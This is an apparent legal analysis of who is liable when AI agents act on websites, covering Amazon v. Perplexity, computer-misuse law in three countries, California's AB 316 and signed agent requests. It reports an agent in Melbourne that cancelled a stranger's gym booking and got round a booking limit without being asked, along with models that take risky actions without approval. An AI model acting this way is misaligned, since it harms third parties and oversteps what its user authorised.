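The panel interpreted accessing a computer as entering the computer system itself. Perplexity's servers never entered Amazon's system, because they exchanged data only with the user's computer. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive, since they sent the Assistant instructions for what to do inside customers' accounts. The panel answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers, and that it was the user who entered them, with the Assistant's help.

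The panel also ruled out the Assistant itself as the one accessing Amazon. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person, while the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool.

The opinion's point that the Assistant is not a person could not have decided the case alone. The definition of "whoever" that the panel cited includes companies, so Perplexity could have been liable for using a tool to break in. It avoided liability because the panel regarded the Assistant as the *user's* tool. The user had asked for the task, and the user's browser had made the requests.

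The panel supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in Amazon's civil case because the same words define the crime. If Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers illegally, its users might be committing a crime by helping it, and the panel did not think Congress intended that.

Power Ventures lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2016 on the question of authorisation. The court assumed, without much discussion, that Power itself had accessed Facebook's servers, whereas Perplexity disputed that it had accessed Amazon's. The panel compared Comet with the browser extension in a later case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*. That extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did much more than the extension, but in both cases the company's servers did not contact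 the platform directly.

This distinction is weak, since both companies used software to act in people's accounts after the platform had told them to stop. Perplexity's agent could have done the same shopping from a Perplexity data centre, and the company might then have lost. Still, the CFAA is about access to computers, so it is reasonable for liability to depend on whose computer made the connection.

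Amazon's claim under the California statute failed for the same reason. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called Chesney's decision "shockingly poor", welcomed the result. But in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), he also emphasised how little the panel had decided. The panel wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and limited its holding to access under the CFAA, on the evidence in this case. It left tort claims open and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

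### Back in the trial court

In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The panel's decision therefore binds federal trial courts in the western states, but courts elsewhere may disagree with it.

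The lawsuit continued after the appeal. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If the disputed statement is about which computers contacted Amazon, Amazon is challenging the fact that won Perplexity the appeal. The panel had ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far, so new evidence could change the outcome. Constantin also observes that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

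### Amazon's control and the user's choice

Amazon argues that a business may decide which intermediaries it deals with. When it blocked Meta's agent Muse in September, its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that shopping agents, like food delivery apps and online travel agencies, should operate openly and respect a company's decision about whether to take part.

There is also a security argument. Comet sent images of private account pages to a company that Amazon had not approved, and Judge Chesney counted the transfer of user data against Perplexity. A platform that can't recognise an agent can't block that agent alone when it misbehaves, or tell its vendor what went wrong. This matters more for bookings than for most Amazon purchases, because a user can accept risks to her own account but not on behalf of the person ahead of her on a waiting list. Only the platform can protect that person.

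Perplexity argued in its opening brief, summarised by PPC Land (2026), that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their own users had chosen to install. It also said that Amazon was protecting its advertising and its opportunities to sell customers more. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in a year, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), and an agent can shop without its user seeing the ads.

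Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University says that it and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the law. Their arguments are in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which also supports Perplexity. Browser makers have an interest in the outcome. If a website could turn an unwelcome browser feature into a federal offence by sending the browser's maker a letter, it would have considerable power over what people run on their own computers.

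The panel found this side more persuasive, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". That is a good argument when an agent does what its user could have done by hand in her own account, but it doesn't help a gym member who loses her place. That member's interests were not before the court, however, and letting Amazon block shopping agents would have been an indirect way to protect her.

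### Inducing somebody else to enter

Airlines and online travel agencies do not always work the way Amazon wanted, although Hendrickson said they already did. One counterexample is Ryanair's long dispute with Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com. Ryanair sued Booking Holdings in Delaware in 2020 for selling Ryanair flights without permission. Booking.com got the flights through outside suppliers, which used the part of Ryanair's site where customers log in to book.

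Booking.com's defence resembled Perplexity's. It argued that another party had entered Ryanair's computers. Judge William Bryson let the case proceed, reasoning that a company can violate the CFAA by directing or inducing someone else to enter without authorisation. In July 2024, a jury found that Booking.com had done this and put Ryanair's loss at $5,000, exactly the minimum required. Bryson threw out the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved even that much loss. Ryanair prevailed on inducement but will lose the case unless an appeals court restores the verdict.

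Booking wanted the flights for its own business, so the suppliers were serving Booking's purposes, whereas a personal agent's errand starts with the user. The agent's vendor would look more like Booking if it advertised the agent as a way to get into classes that were full or not yet open for booking. The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, and a platform that can choose where to sue might prefer to sue there.

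Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, sees another possible basis for holding the vendor liable in Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with buying software. Goldman understands that the brokers operated the software but RMG kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests through network addresses associated with RMG. Ticketmaster still won against RMG. Goldman wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning means that Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether Amazon ought to beat Perplexity on other legal theories. He suggests the two decisions might be consistent if a software provider becomes responsible once it helps enough, though he calls that line "undefined and currently invisible".

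The judge based the RMG injunction on copyright, on the law against bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works, and on Ticketmaster's terms of use. She would not base it on the CFAA because Ticketmaster, like Ryanair later, had not shown $5,000 in loss. RMG also relayed requests, which would weaken any claim that it had no contact with Ticketmaster's servers.

Contract claims have worked for platforms in other cases. LinkedIn could not persuade the Ninth Circuit that hiQ Labs, which copied public profiles, was violating the CFAA. But LinkedIn later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after the trial court found that hiQ had broken its user agreement, according to Ropes & Gray. A contract claim is harder to make against an agent vendor, because it is the user who accepts the platform's terms. The platform might have to argue that the vendor also accepted them or wrongfully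 encouraged its customers to break them.

### When the agent uses a flaw

Suppose an agent designed like Comet runs on a member's laptop and cancels a stranger's place at the imaginary gym. A literal reading of the Ninth Circuit's decision would still protect the vendor, because the member's browser sent the request. The missing check affects a different element, authorisation, which the panel did not reach. The Supreme Court's *Van Buren* decision ties authorisation to whether part of a system is off limits.

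But the Ninth Circuit's other reasons would carry less weight here. The panel did not want to stretch an anti-hacking law to cover ordinary shopping, but tampering with a stranger's booking is much closer to hacking. A ruling against this vendor also would not threaten everyone who uses an AI browser. A court that wanted to hold the vendor responsible could point out that the Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the evidence about Comet and Amazon.

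It is also harder to say that the user did it. Perplexity had argued that any intent to enter protected pages belonged to the user, because the Assistant acted at the user's direction. In Melbourne, by his own account, Bird asked his agent a question and it cancelled a reservation. He had not directed that step, OpenClaw's developers did not know about it, and the agent is not a person. The CFAA requires intentional access, so a court could find that nobody violated it, even though a stranger lost a reservation.

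Another section of the Act forbids knowingly causing the transmission of a command and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, which could cover a wrongly deleted booking. Because this section does not depend on access, Perplexity's winning argument would not defeat such a claim. But the platform would have to prove that the vendor intended the damage, and a vendor surprised by what its agent did would not have intended it.

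Negligence requires no such intent. The gym or the displaced member could argue that a careful vendor would have made its agent ask before cancelling anything, and California's AB 316 would prevent the vendor from defending itself by saying that the AI had acted autonomously. But courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and few people would hire a lawyer over a missed gym class. The gym has more reason to sue, though the vendor would reply that the gym's own software accepted the cancellation.

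A vendor's legal position gets worse once it knows that its agent is misusing a site. If a platform reports that an agent has been cancelling other people's bookings and the vendor changes nothing, the vendor could have foreseen the next cancellation. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the access would still be the user's, not the vendor's, even after a warning letter. But the letter could help prove negligence, or inducement in a court that accepts Bryson's theory.

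### Agents that run in the cloud

Muse differs from Comet on the point that mattered most to the panel, which was whose computer contacts the platform. Meta said at launch that Muse would run on a virtual machine in Meta's own cloud, TechSpot reports. A court following the Ninth Circuit could therefore well find that Meta itself has accessed the platform. *Power Ventures* would then apply, and a clear refusal from the platform would outweigh the user's permission. If such an agent also exploited a flaw, its vendor would already have lost its best defence, that it did not access the platform itself.

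Meta could reply that a company that rents out computers does not itself access every website its customers visit on them. Goldman mentions a copyright case in which Cablevision's customers recorded television programmes on equipment the company kept. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. But those customers chose what to record, whereas an agent's user makes one request and Meta's model then chooses the steps.

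Wilson Sonsini advise agent vendors to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. This is sound legal advice, but it may make exploits harder to catch. An agent on a home computer shares its user's network address, which makes it harder for a platform to recognise. A vendor that runs its agents in the cloud can watch what they send and stop all of them at once if it learns of a problem. The decision is a legal reason for vendors to give up some of that control.

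### OpenClaw and the model developer

No company in the Melbourne case was in quite the same position as Perplexity. OpenClaw is open-source software that ran on Bird's side, and the project did not need to receive information from the gym or choose the agent's next step. If the gym had been in California, the project would have had a stronger argument than Perplexity that it did not access the gym's server.

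Developers who publish code could still face a claim under California's computer-crime statute. One part of the statute, which Amazon did not rely on for its injunction, forbids knowingly providing a means of accessing a computer in violation of the statute. That might apply to a program written to get past one booking site's rules. OpenClaw is a general-purpose tool, and its developers would have to know much more than that someone might misuse it. Even if a platform won, it could not recall the copies already on people's computers.

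Anthropic supplied the model, and its position looks more like Perplexity's. The user's software sends the model a description of what has happened so far, and the model returns the next step. Similarly, Perplexity's servers received screenshots and returned instructions. If sending instructions to a user's computer does not count as accessing the site that computer visits, then Anthropic did not access the gym's server either, although its model chose the cancellation. The developer of an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves, would be even further removed from the access because it would not send the instructions.

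A plaintiff suing Anthropic for negligence would first cite the company's warning, in its system card, that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking. The warning would be used to show that Anthropic could foresee the harm. Anthropic would respond that it had told developers about the problem, and that the software around the model determines which actions need the user's approval. The second argument is weaker if Anthropic also sells the agent, because it then controls both the model and the approval step.

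## Is the user who sent the agent liable?

A user who asks an agent for an ordinary booking, and learns about the exploit only afterwards, has probably committed no computer crime in the United States, Australia or Britain. The main offences in all three require that a person meant to cause the access or the change, or knew he had no right to cause it. His risk of criminal liability grows if he knows about a flaw and sends the agent back. He could also owe money to the platform or the customer who lost out, though usually not much.

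No court seems to have decided such a case. ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Hacks Gym Booking System in Australia's First Autonomous Cyberattack*, a summary on a security news aggregator, says that nobody had taken legal action over the Melbourne gym incident, and the news coverage mentions no charge or lawsuit. No Australian court has considered who is liable, so the summary goes too far when it says that no party is currently liable under Australian law.

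### If the agent is a tool, the user goes in

In ruling for Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the agent as a tool and the user as the one who enters the site. The panel wanted to protect users from criminal liability, but this reasoning makes them the principal actors.

This does no harm to an ordinary shopper, as long as she is allowed to use the site. The law firm ZwillGen points out in its *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) that the panel never decided whether anyone's access was unauthorised. In his comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could now bring computer-misuse claims against them.

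Any such claim would raise the questions of whether the user, through the agent, accessed something without authority and whether he intended to.

### Is there a gate if the server never checks?

The leading case on authority is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA.

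In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), Stanford law professor Orin Kerr explains that under the test the Court adopted, a person violates the Act by getting past a closed gate. An outside hacker enters a computer he has no permission to use at all. An inside hacker has permission to use the computer but enters a part of it that is closed to him, such as a file or folder. Van Buren was neither, because the database was open to him and the rule limiting its use to police work was not a gate.

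A gym member who has logged in could violate the CFAA only as an inside hacker, meaning someone who exceeds their authorized access. If his agent books a class forty days ahead despite the seven-day limit, it breaks a rule about timing, but it uses a booking function and a timetable that are open to every member. That looks a lot like Van Buren's case. According to the US Congressional Research Service, the Court rejected the government's reading partly because it would have covered any circumstance-based limit, even one in a private agreement. Booking too early is therefore probably not a CFAA violation.

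Cancelling a stranger's reservation is harder to classify. The member has no legitimate reason to access her record, so it resembles a closed part of the system, but the server doesn't block access to it. *Van Buren* doesn't settle whether a restriction the server doesn't enforce counts as a gate. In one footnote, the Court linked authorisation to authentication, or whether a user's credentials let him through. In another, it declined to decide whether only technological limits count or contracts and policies can too. The EFF, which wants the Act to require a technical barrier, acknowledges that the Court neither adopted nor rejected that view.

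Kerr would separate real barriers from "speed bumps", partly by asking what most people regard as an invasion of someone else's private space. That gives a prosecutor a decent argument about the cancellation, since few people think a missing check entitles them to a stranger's place. But Kerr favours an authentication test, which could help either side. The prosecution could argue that the member's password was meant to admit him only to his own bookings, and the defence could reply that he got past no password to reach hers.

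Lawyers in *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (Chagares, 2014) argued over a server that did not check who was requesting data. In 2010, AT&T's login page filled in an iPad customer's email address when the server received their SIM card's serial number. Daniel Spitler noticed that the server would do this for anyone who supplied a valid number. He and Andrew Auernheimer used a program to collect 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave the list to a reporter.

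A jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer of conspiring to violate the CFAA and of identity fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In April 2014, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit vacated the conviction because the trial had taken place in the wrong state. The men had been in California and Arkansas, and the servers in Texas and Georgia. The court said the appeal raised complex and novel issues, but it ruled only on where the case could be tried.

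It did leave a hint. New Jersey's own computer-crime law requires proof that the defendant got round a password or some other barrier in the code, and Chagares wrote in a footnote that the trial had produced no such evidence. The program had merely "scraped information that AT&T unintentionally published". The footnote concerns state law and didn't settle even that. (Kerr argued the appeal for Auernheimer, and later urged the Supreme Court to adopt a code-based test in *Van Buren*, so he is a participant in this dispute as well as an expert on it.)

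Auernheimer's defence would only partly apply to the gym case. AT&T's server gave the addresses to anyone, without a login, whereas the gym's server accepts cancellations only from members. Auernheimer also copied data without changing it, while the agent deleted something that belonged to another customer. The CFAA's definition of exceeding authorised access covers altering information as well as obtaining it.

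In May 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking a contract or terms of service. Prosecutors were to look for a division, created by code or configuration, between parts of the computer. A defendant could argue that the gym's missing check meant there was no such division, while a prosecutor could point to the separate member accounts. The policy also protected good-faith security research, but only if the researcher tried to avoid harming anyone. An agent that tests a flaw on a real person's reservation would not qualify. The policy gives defendants no rights in court. The department can also change it at any time, so it is safer to check the current Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors, than to rely on the 2022 text.

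### What the user asked for

The CFAA punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds authorised access. The basic offence carries up to a year in prison and doesn't require proof of financial loss, so a user's best defence may be that he didn't intend the agent's unauthorised access.

Suppose three members of the imaginary gym use the same agent. Nadia asks it to book her into Tuesday's class, and it cancels somebody's reservation to make room. She intended it to use the gym's booking system, which she is entitled to do, but she didn't intend the cancellation, the only part that might be unauthorised. Being careless in trusting the agent would not amount to intent. She would be in more trouble if she suspected what the agent was doing and deliberately avoided finding out, because American courts can treat that as knowledge.

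Tom is fourth on a gym's waiting list and asks whether the agent can get him to the top. His words don't show that he wanted anyone removed. Some gyms give priority to members on a more expensive plan, and the front desk may be able to move people, so he could have been hoping for a legitimate route. His request would look worse if he had said "Do whatever it takes" or had just watched the agent get around another rule.

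Bird's position was close to Tom's. By most accounts, he already knew that the agent could book beyond the gym's limit when he asked about the waitlist, and the agent then removed the person in first place. But The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent had already removed that person when Bird asked. If so, his question cannot have caused the removal. The times of his messages and the gym's log would settle the order of events, and they would matter more to his legal position than how language models work.

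Ruth asks for a class, later learns that the agent booked it forty days ahead, and keeps the place. Any access to the gym's computer had ended before she knew about it, and keeping a booking is not a new entry. But if she tells the agent to do the same every week, she knows what it will do and intends the result, which puts her in much the same legal position as someone who sends the requests by hand. Bird, by contrast, tried to have the cancellation undone and approved a warning to the software provider.

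Another part of the CFAA, which Chagares mentions, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and *recklessly* causes damage. It does not cover a careless user who is a paying member with a working login, because it is limited to access "without authorization", which in *Van Buren*'s terms means access by outsiders.

Agents make a user's intent easier to investigate, because the user types instructions to the agent and often gets back a written account of what it did. Someone who exploits a flaw by hand may leave no record of what they were thinking.

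### Australian and British law

The main Australian offences are in the *Criminal Code Act 1995*. Potts Lawyers' *Unauthorised Modification Of Data To Cause Impairment* reproduces the one closest to the Melbourne facts. *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets*, a parliamentary committee's report on cyber crime, summarises another offence, which protects "restricted data". Britain's equivalents are in the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*.

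| Offence | What the person does | What the person must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 477.2 | Causes an unauthorised modification of data | "knows the modification is unauthorised", and is reckless about whether it impairs access to data or the data's reliability |
| Australia, section 478.1 | Causes unauthorised access to restricted data, or modifies it | Intends the access or modification, and knows that it is unauthorised |
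| UK, section 1 | Makes a computer perform a function in order to reach a program or data | "intent to secure access", and knowledge at the time that the access is unauthorised |
| UK, section 3 | Does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | "knows that it is unauthorised", and intends to impair a computer or data, or is reckless about doing so |

The Australian and British laws depend much less on gates than the American one does. In Australia, a modification is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to cause it. The *Cybercrime Act 2001*, which created the offences, defines modification to include removing data. A member isn't entitled to remove a stranger from a waiting list, even if the server lets him. In Britain, the question is whether he had consent from someone with the right to control the computer. A gym doesn't consent to the removal just by failing to program a check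 that would block it.

The missing check would still matter to a charge involving restricted data, because the data must be restricted by an "access control system". The law firm Armstrong Legal quotes this definition from a matching offence in the Australian Capital Territory, and the federal definition is the same. A defence lawyer could argue that the gym's server did not restrict cancellations at all. A prosecutor could reply that members have to log in, or could use section 477.2 instead, which covers any data.

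It would also be fairly easy to show that the user caused the change. Under the Australian Code, a person causes a modification if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and sending an agent into the booking system with a goal might well be enough. Section 3 of the British Act covers causing an act to be done as well as doing it.

Every offence in the table requires the user to know that the access or change was unauthorised. Nadia did not know, so she is not guilty in either country. Recklessness about the effects of a change is not enough, because the prosecution must also prove that the user knew the change was unauthorised. Tom is guilty only if he knew that the agent would do something the gym had not allowed. Section 1 of the British Act requires that knowledge *at the time* the computer performs the function, so it would not cover Ruth's first booking but might cover her second.

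Potts Lawyers also quote a more serious Australian offence, section 477.1, but it requires an intention to commit or help commit a serious crime, which a user who only wants a place in a fitness class doesn't have.

### What the platform can do to its user

An innocent user is more likely to be liable under contract law. A member who agreed not to use automated tools breaks that promise when she sends an agent, whatever she intended. Many sites' terms also make the account holder responsible for everything done through the account. Nadia could therefore be in breach of contract even if she committed no crime.

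The most likely penalty is a closed account. The gym can do that on its own in an afternoon, much as Resy temporarily suspended an Instinct user. A lawsuit would rarely be worthwhile, because damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and the gym has lost no money. A civil claim under the CFAA would also face the $5,000 minimum loss requirement, which Ryanair failed to meet.

A banned user who returns runs a greater risk of liability, because under *Power Ventures* access is unauthorised once a platform has clearly refused it. If the gym bans Tom and he sends his agent back through a new account, he can't easily claim he thought he had permission.

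Ropes & Gray list trespass to chattels among the other claims a platform might bring over automated access. This tort covers interference with another person's movable property, and American courts have extended it to computers. California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage the computer or impair its working. One cancellation would hardly slow the gym's server. Thousands of members' agents checking for places every few seconds might slow it, but it would be hard to blame any one member.

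Goldman sees a dilemma in these claims. If a website owner's wishes have the force of law, people can incur serious liability by visiting a site without first checking its rules. Yet Amazon had made its wishes clear, and website owners need some legal power to stop attacks. Goldman expects owners to claim more of that power than they should have. For a user, the outcome may depend on whether they saw the rule, and an agent that uses a site's API may never show it to them.

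### The customer who lost her place

The displaced member has no contract with the user, so she would probably have to sue him for negligence. She would need to show that he owed her a duty of care, that he fell short of it and that this caused her a loss she can recover.

Lawyers who commented on the Melbourne case mostly had this sort of liability in mind. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that "only a legal person can be liable at law". The Next Web repeated the remark, which rules out only the agent. Jeannie Paterson, a law professor, went further. She considers the law clear and would hold people responsible for foreseeable harm by their agents even if they had not intended it, according to the Greek technology article *Τελικά ποιος είναι υπεύθυνος για παράνομες πράξεις* (Amprazis, 2026).

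The Greek verb leaves it unclear whether Paterson meant a person who develops an agent or one who deploys it. An English summary by the news aggregator AInauten uses the word "deployer" and applies her view mainly to companies. Bird installed OpenClaw, connected it to a model and gave it his accounts, so he could be a deployer in the ordinary sense. Someone who taps a button in Meta's Muse app is less clearly one. Amprazis also cites the director of the University of Melbourne's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics, who sees considerable legal and ethical ambiguity about what agents do by themselves.

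On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. The statement doesn't bind courts. Its main conclusion, according to the law firm Freshfields, is that existing English law can generally deal with such harm without a special regime. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer could be liable for what an AI does autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* says an earlier draft treated AI in many cases as a tool "of those who exercise relevant control over it".

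Control is a sensible test, but it doesn't always make the user liable. Bird could choose his agent's permissions, while Anthropic had trained the model that chose the cancellation. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), which discusses OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, asks whether an AI agent is legally its owner's agent, and whether the owner might be vicariously or even strictly liable. Any of these could make a user pay for harm that he took reasonable care to avoid. Agency and vicarious liability seem unlikely to apply without a change in the law, because the law normally expects an agent or an employee to be a person, and the taskforce starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality.

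The remaining question is what a careful user would have foreseen. Early in 2026, few people would have expected that asking an agent to book a gym class would make a stranger lose her place. Not having foreseen such harm becomes a weaker excuse with each widely reported incident, and it was never a very strong one for OpenClaw users, given Durnas's warning against using the software. It is weaker still for a user who had seen his agent bend a rule or had switched off a setting that made it ask before acting.

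Even a good claim may be worth very little, because the loss is purely financial and no more than the price of a class. The member would do better to ask the gym for her place back, since she does have a contract with the gym.

### California's AB 316

In California, a user can't escape liability by arguing that their AI agent caused the harm autonomously. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* shows that the state bars this defence for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone. The law firm Baker Botts says the rule, introduced by Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), took effect on 1 January 2026 and was aimed at a defence that some AI developers had tried to use.

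The word "used" makes the law broad. It covers the model's developer and the agent's vendor, but also the gym member who typed the request, because the text has no exception for consumers. It would also cover a business that runs an agent for its customers.

AB 316 doesn't make any of them liable. The displaced member must still prove every part of her claim. That claim would usually rest on the state's general rule, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A defendant may still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also present evidence that others were at fault. Nadia could blame the vendor for letting its agent cancel bookings without asking, and the gym for accepting the request.

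The law bars the user from arguing that the agent did it by itself, but he can still argue that he had no reason to expect it. These defences can sound much alike in practice, and a competent lawyer will use the second. The law still changes what the court has to examine, because evidence that the agent chose the step by itself is no longer enough, and the user has to explain why he could not have foreseen it.

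The law also does not affect whether a user committed a crime. It applies to civil actions over harm to a plaintiff, and a state cannot change the elements of a federal offence. A Californian user charged under the CFAA could therefore still argue that he did not intend the cancellation because the agent chose it without his knowledge.

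## Can a website verify whose agent is visiting, and would that prevent misuse?

A website can check which company is behind a visiting agent if the company signs the agent's requests with a cryptographic key. By late 2026, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta were signing at least some of their agents' requests. The signature doesn't identify the user or show what the user allowed. It would not have stopped the agent in Melbourne from cancelling a stranger's reservation.

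### Why the older signals are weak

Every browser sends a user-agent string with its requests, a line of text that names the browser and its version. The sender writes this text, and the site cannot confirm it. Perplexity declined to use it to identify Comet, and a reseller can label a bot as ChatGPT by changing the string.

An honest agent may also have a reason to look like an ordinary browser. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source software underneath Google's Chrome, may identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. When Willison inspected a request from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the label named Chrome, and only a separate signature pointed to ChatGPT.

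Sites can also compare a visitor's network address with a list that the agent's vendor publishes. An address is harder to fake than a label, but many agents run on rented cloud computers, and cloud providers reassign addresses among customers. The method does not work for an agent on a user's own laptop, because it shares the network address of her home connection.

A site's robots.txt file lists which programs should stay off which pages. It works only if the programs' owners choose to obey it. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI and Anthropic respect the file when a user asks their software to fetch a page, but that Google does not apply it to Google-Agent, its label for agents that act for users. A site that wants to keep Google-Agent out has to block it on the server, as it would block a person. Google's choice is defensible, since a person's browser ignores robots.txt too. The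 file is also poorly suited to bookings, because a site can use it to ask programs to stay off a page but not to state a rule such as the imaginary gym's seven-day limit.

### How a signed request works

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 to give agents a label that others can't copy. Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. The proposal applies an existing standard, HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), to automated visitors. It uses a private key to make signatures and a public key that can only check them.

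Suppose a vendor's agent visits the imaginary gym's site to book a class.

1. The vendor creates the two keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software takes certain parts of the request, including at least the gym's domain name, and signs them with the private key. It adds the time of signing and an expiry time.
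3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines of information: the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address of the vendor's directory.
4. The gym's server, or a security company that screens the gym's visitors, fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody has altered the signed parts or the signature has expired. The server keeps a copy of the key for later visits.
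5. The gym applies its own policy. It can admit the agent, slow it down or turn it away, and it can record the vendor's address in its log.

A valid signature proves only that somebody who holds the private key signed the request. It establishes "nothing about who operates the Agent, whether the Agent is benign", as Meunier and Major put it. If the directory is at chatgpt.com, the gym can reasonably conclude that OpenAI sent the agent, because OpenAI controls that address. If the gym has never heard of the directory's address, the signature only lets it recognise the same visitor next time. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. The draft does not try to prevent this, because its designers wanted to help honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

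Another weakness is that the draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The vendor can remove the key from its directory, but each site will keep accepting it until the site refreshes its copy of the directory.

A signature's usefulness as evidence depends partly on what it covers. *Chasing Signatures*, an engineering post from the US ticket seller SeatGeek, reproduces a signed request from ChatGPT's agent. OpenAI's signature covered the domain, the type of request and the path (the part of the web address that identifies the function), and it was valid for an hour. That request was only a search for events. A request to cancel a booking often identifies the booking in its body, which the same signature would not cover. The gym could show that OpenAI's agent had used the cancellation function, but it would need its own log to show whose place the agent had cancelled.

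A vendor's signature can cover a digest of the request body, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Meunier and Major do not require this because most automated requests only fetch pages. Vendors whose agents make bookings would be wise to include the digest.

### A draft already in use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on the subject in October 2025. The group's charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set an April 2026 deadline for submitting its main specification for approval. At a meeting in Montreal that November, several participants objected and asked the group to define the problem first, according to IETF minutes (2025). The group did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September 2026. The draft can still change and will expire in March 2027 unless the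 group renews it.

Rijo (2026) observes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that companies ran the protocol in production for about ten months while the working group had no documents of its own. *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI's help page for website owners, explains that OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests. Four companies that host or protect websites (Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and Vercel) check those signatures automatically.

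Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, both signs AI agents' web requests and checks incoming ones. It rents out a browser for developers' agents, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) presents signing as a way to get past security systems that treat all automated visitors as suspicious. A month later, AWS (2025) announced that its firewall, which screens visitors to customers' websites, would automatically allow verified AI agents. AWS also counts unsigned agents as "verified" if it recognises them by a documented network address and a known label.

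Other companies have moved more cautiously. Google signs only some requests and advises site owners to keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it. DataDome, a bot-detection company, noticed the change, and Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that few requests carried a signature. At the end of October, sites still could not rely on signatures to recognise Muse, one of the most widely used personal agents.

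SeatGeek's experience suggests that verifying agents adds little delay once the system works. Each check took less than a thousandth of a second, about 3% of the average delay at the company's gateway, and requests from ordinary fans skipped it. Setting it up took more effort. SeatGeek's engineers first tried to run the check at the outer edge of their network, but their provider's standard tools did not support the kind of signature that OpenAI uses, so they wrote and published their own software. The company that runs a gym's booking system may not have engineers available for this and would probably rely on a security firm.

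The IETF group's charter also limits its work to websites that people use, excluding APIs not intended for human visitors. This matters for bookings because the Melbourne agent apparently used the gym's API. The technique can still be used on APIs, as SeatGeek does by checking signatures on its own API.

### Company, user and permission

A signature of this kind identifies the company that runs the agent. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) advises services to ask separately what the person allowed the agent to do. A booking platform may also want to know who that person is. Different proposals provide different parts of this information.

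In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation, its own identifier instead of identifying only the company. Information attached to the identifier could help people investigate an incident. The gym, for example, could distinguish the agent that cancelled a reservation from thousands of others by the same vendor.

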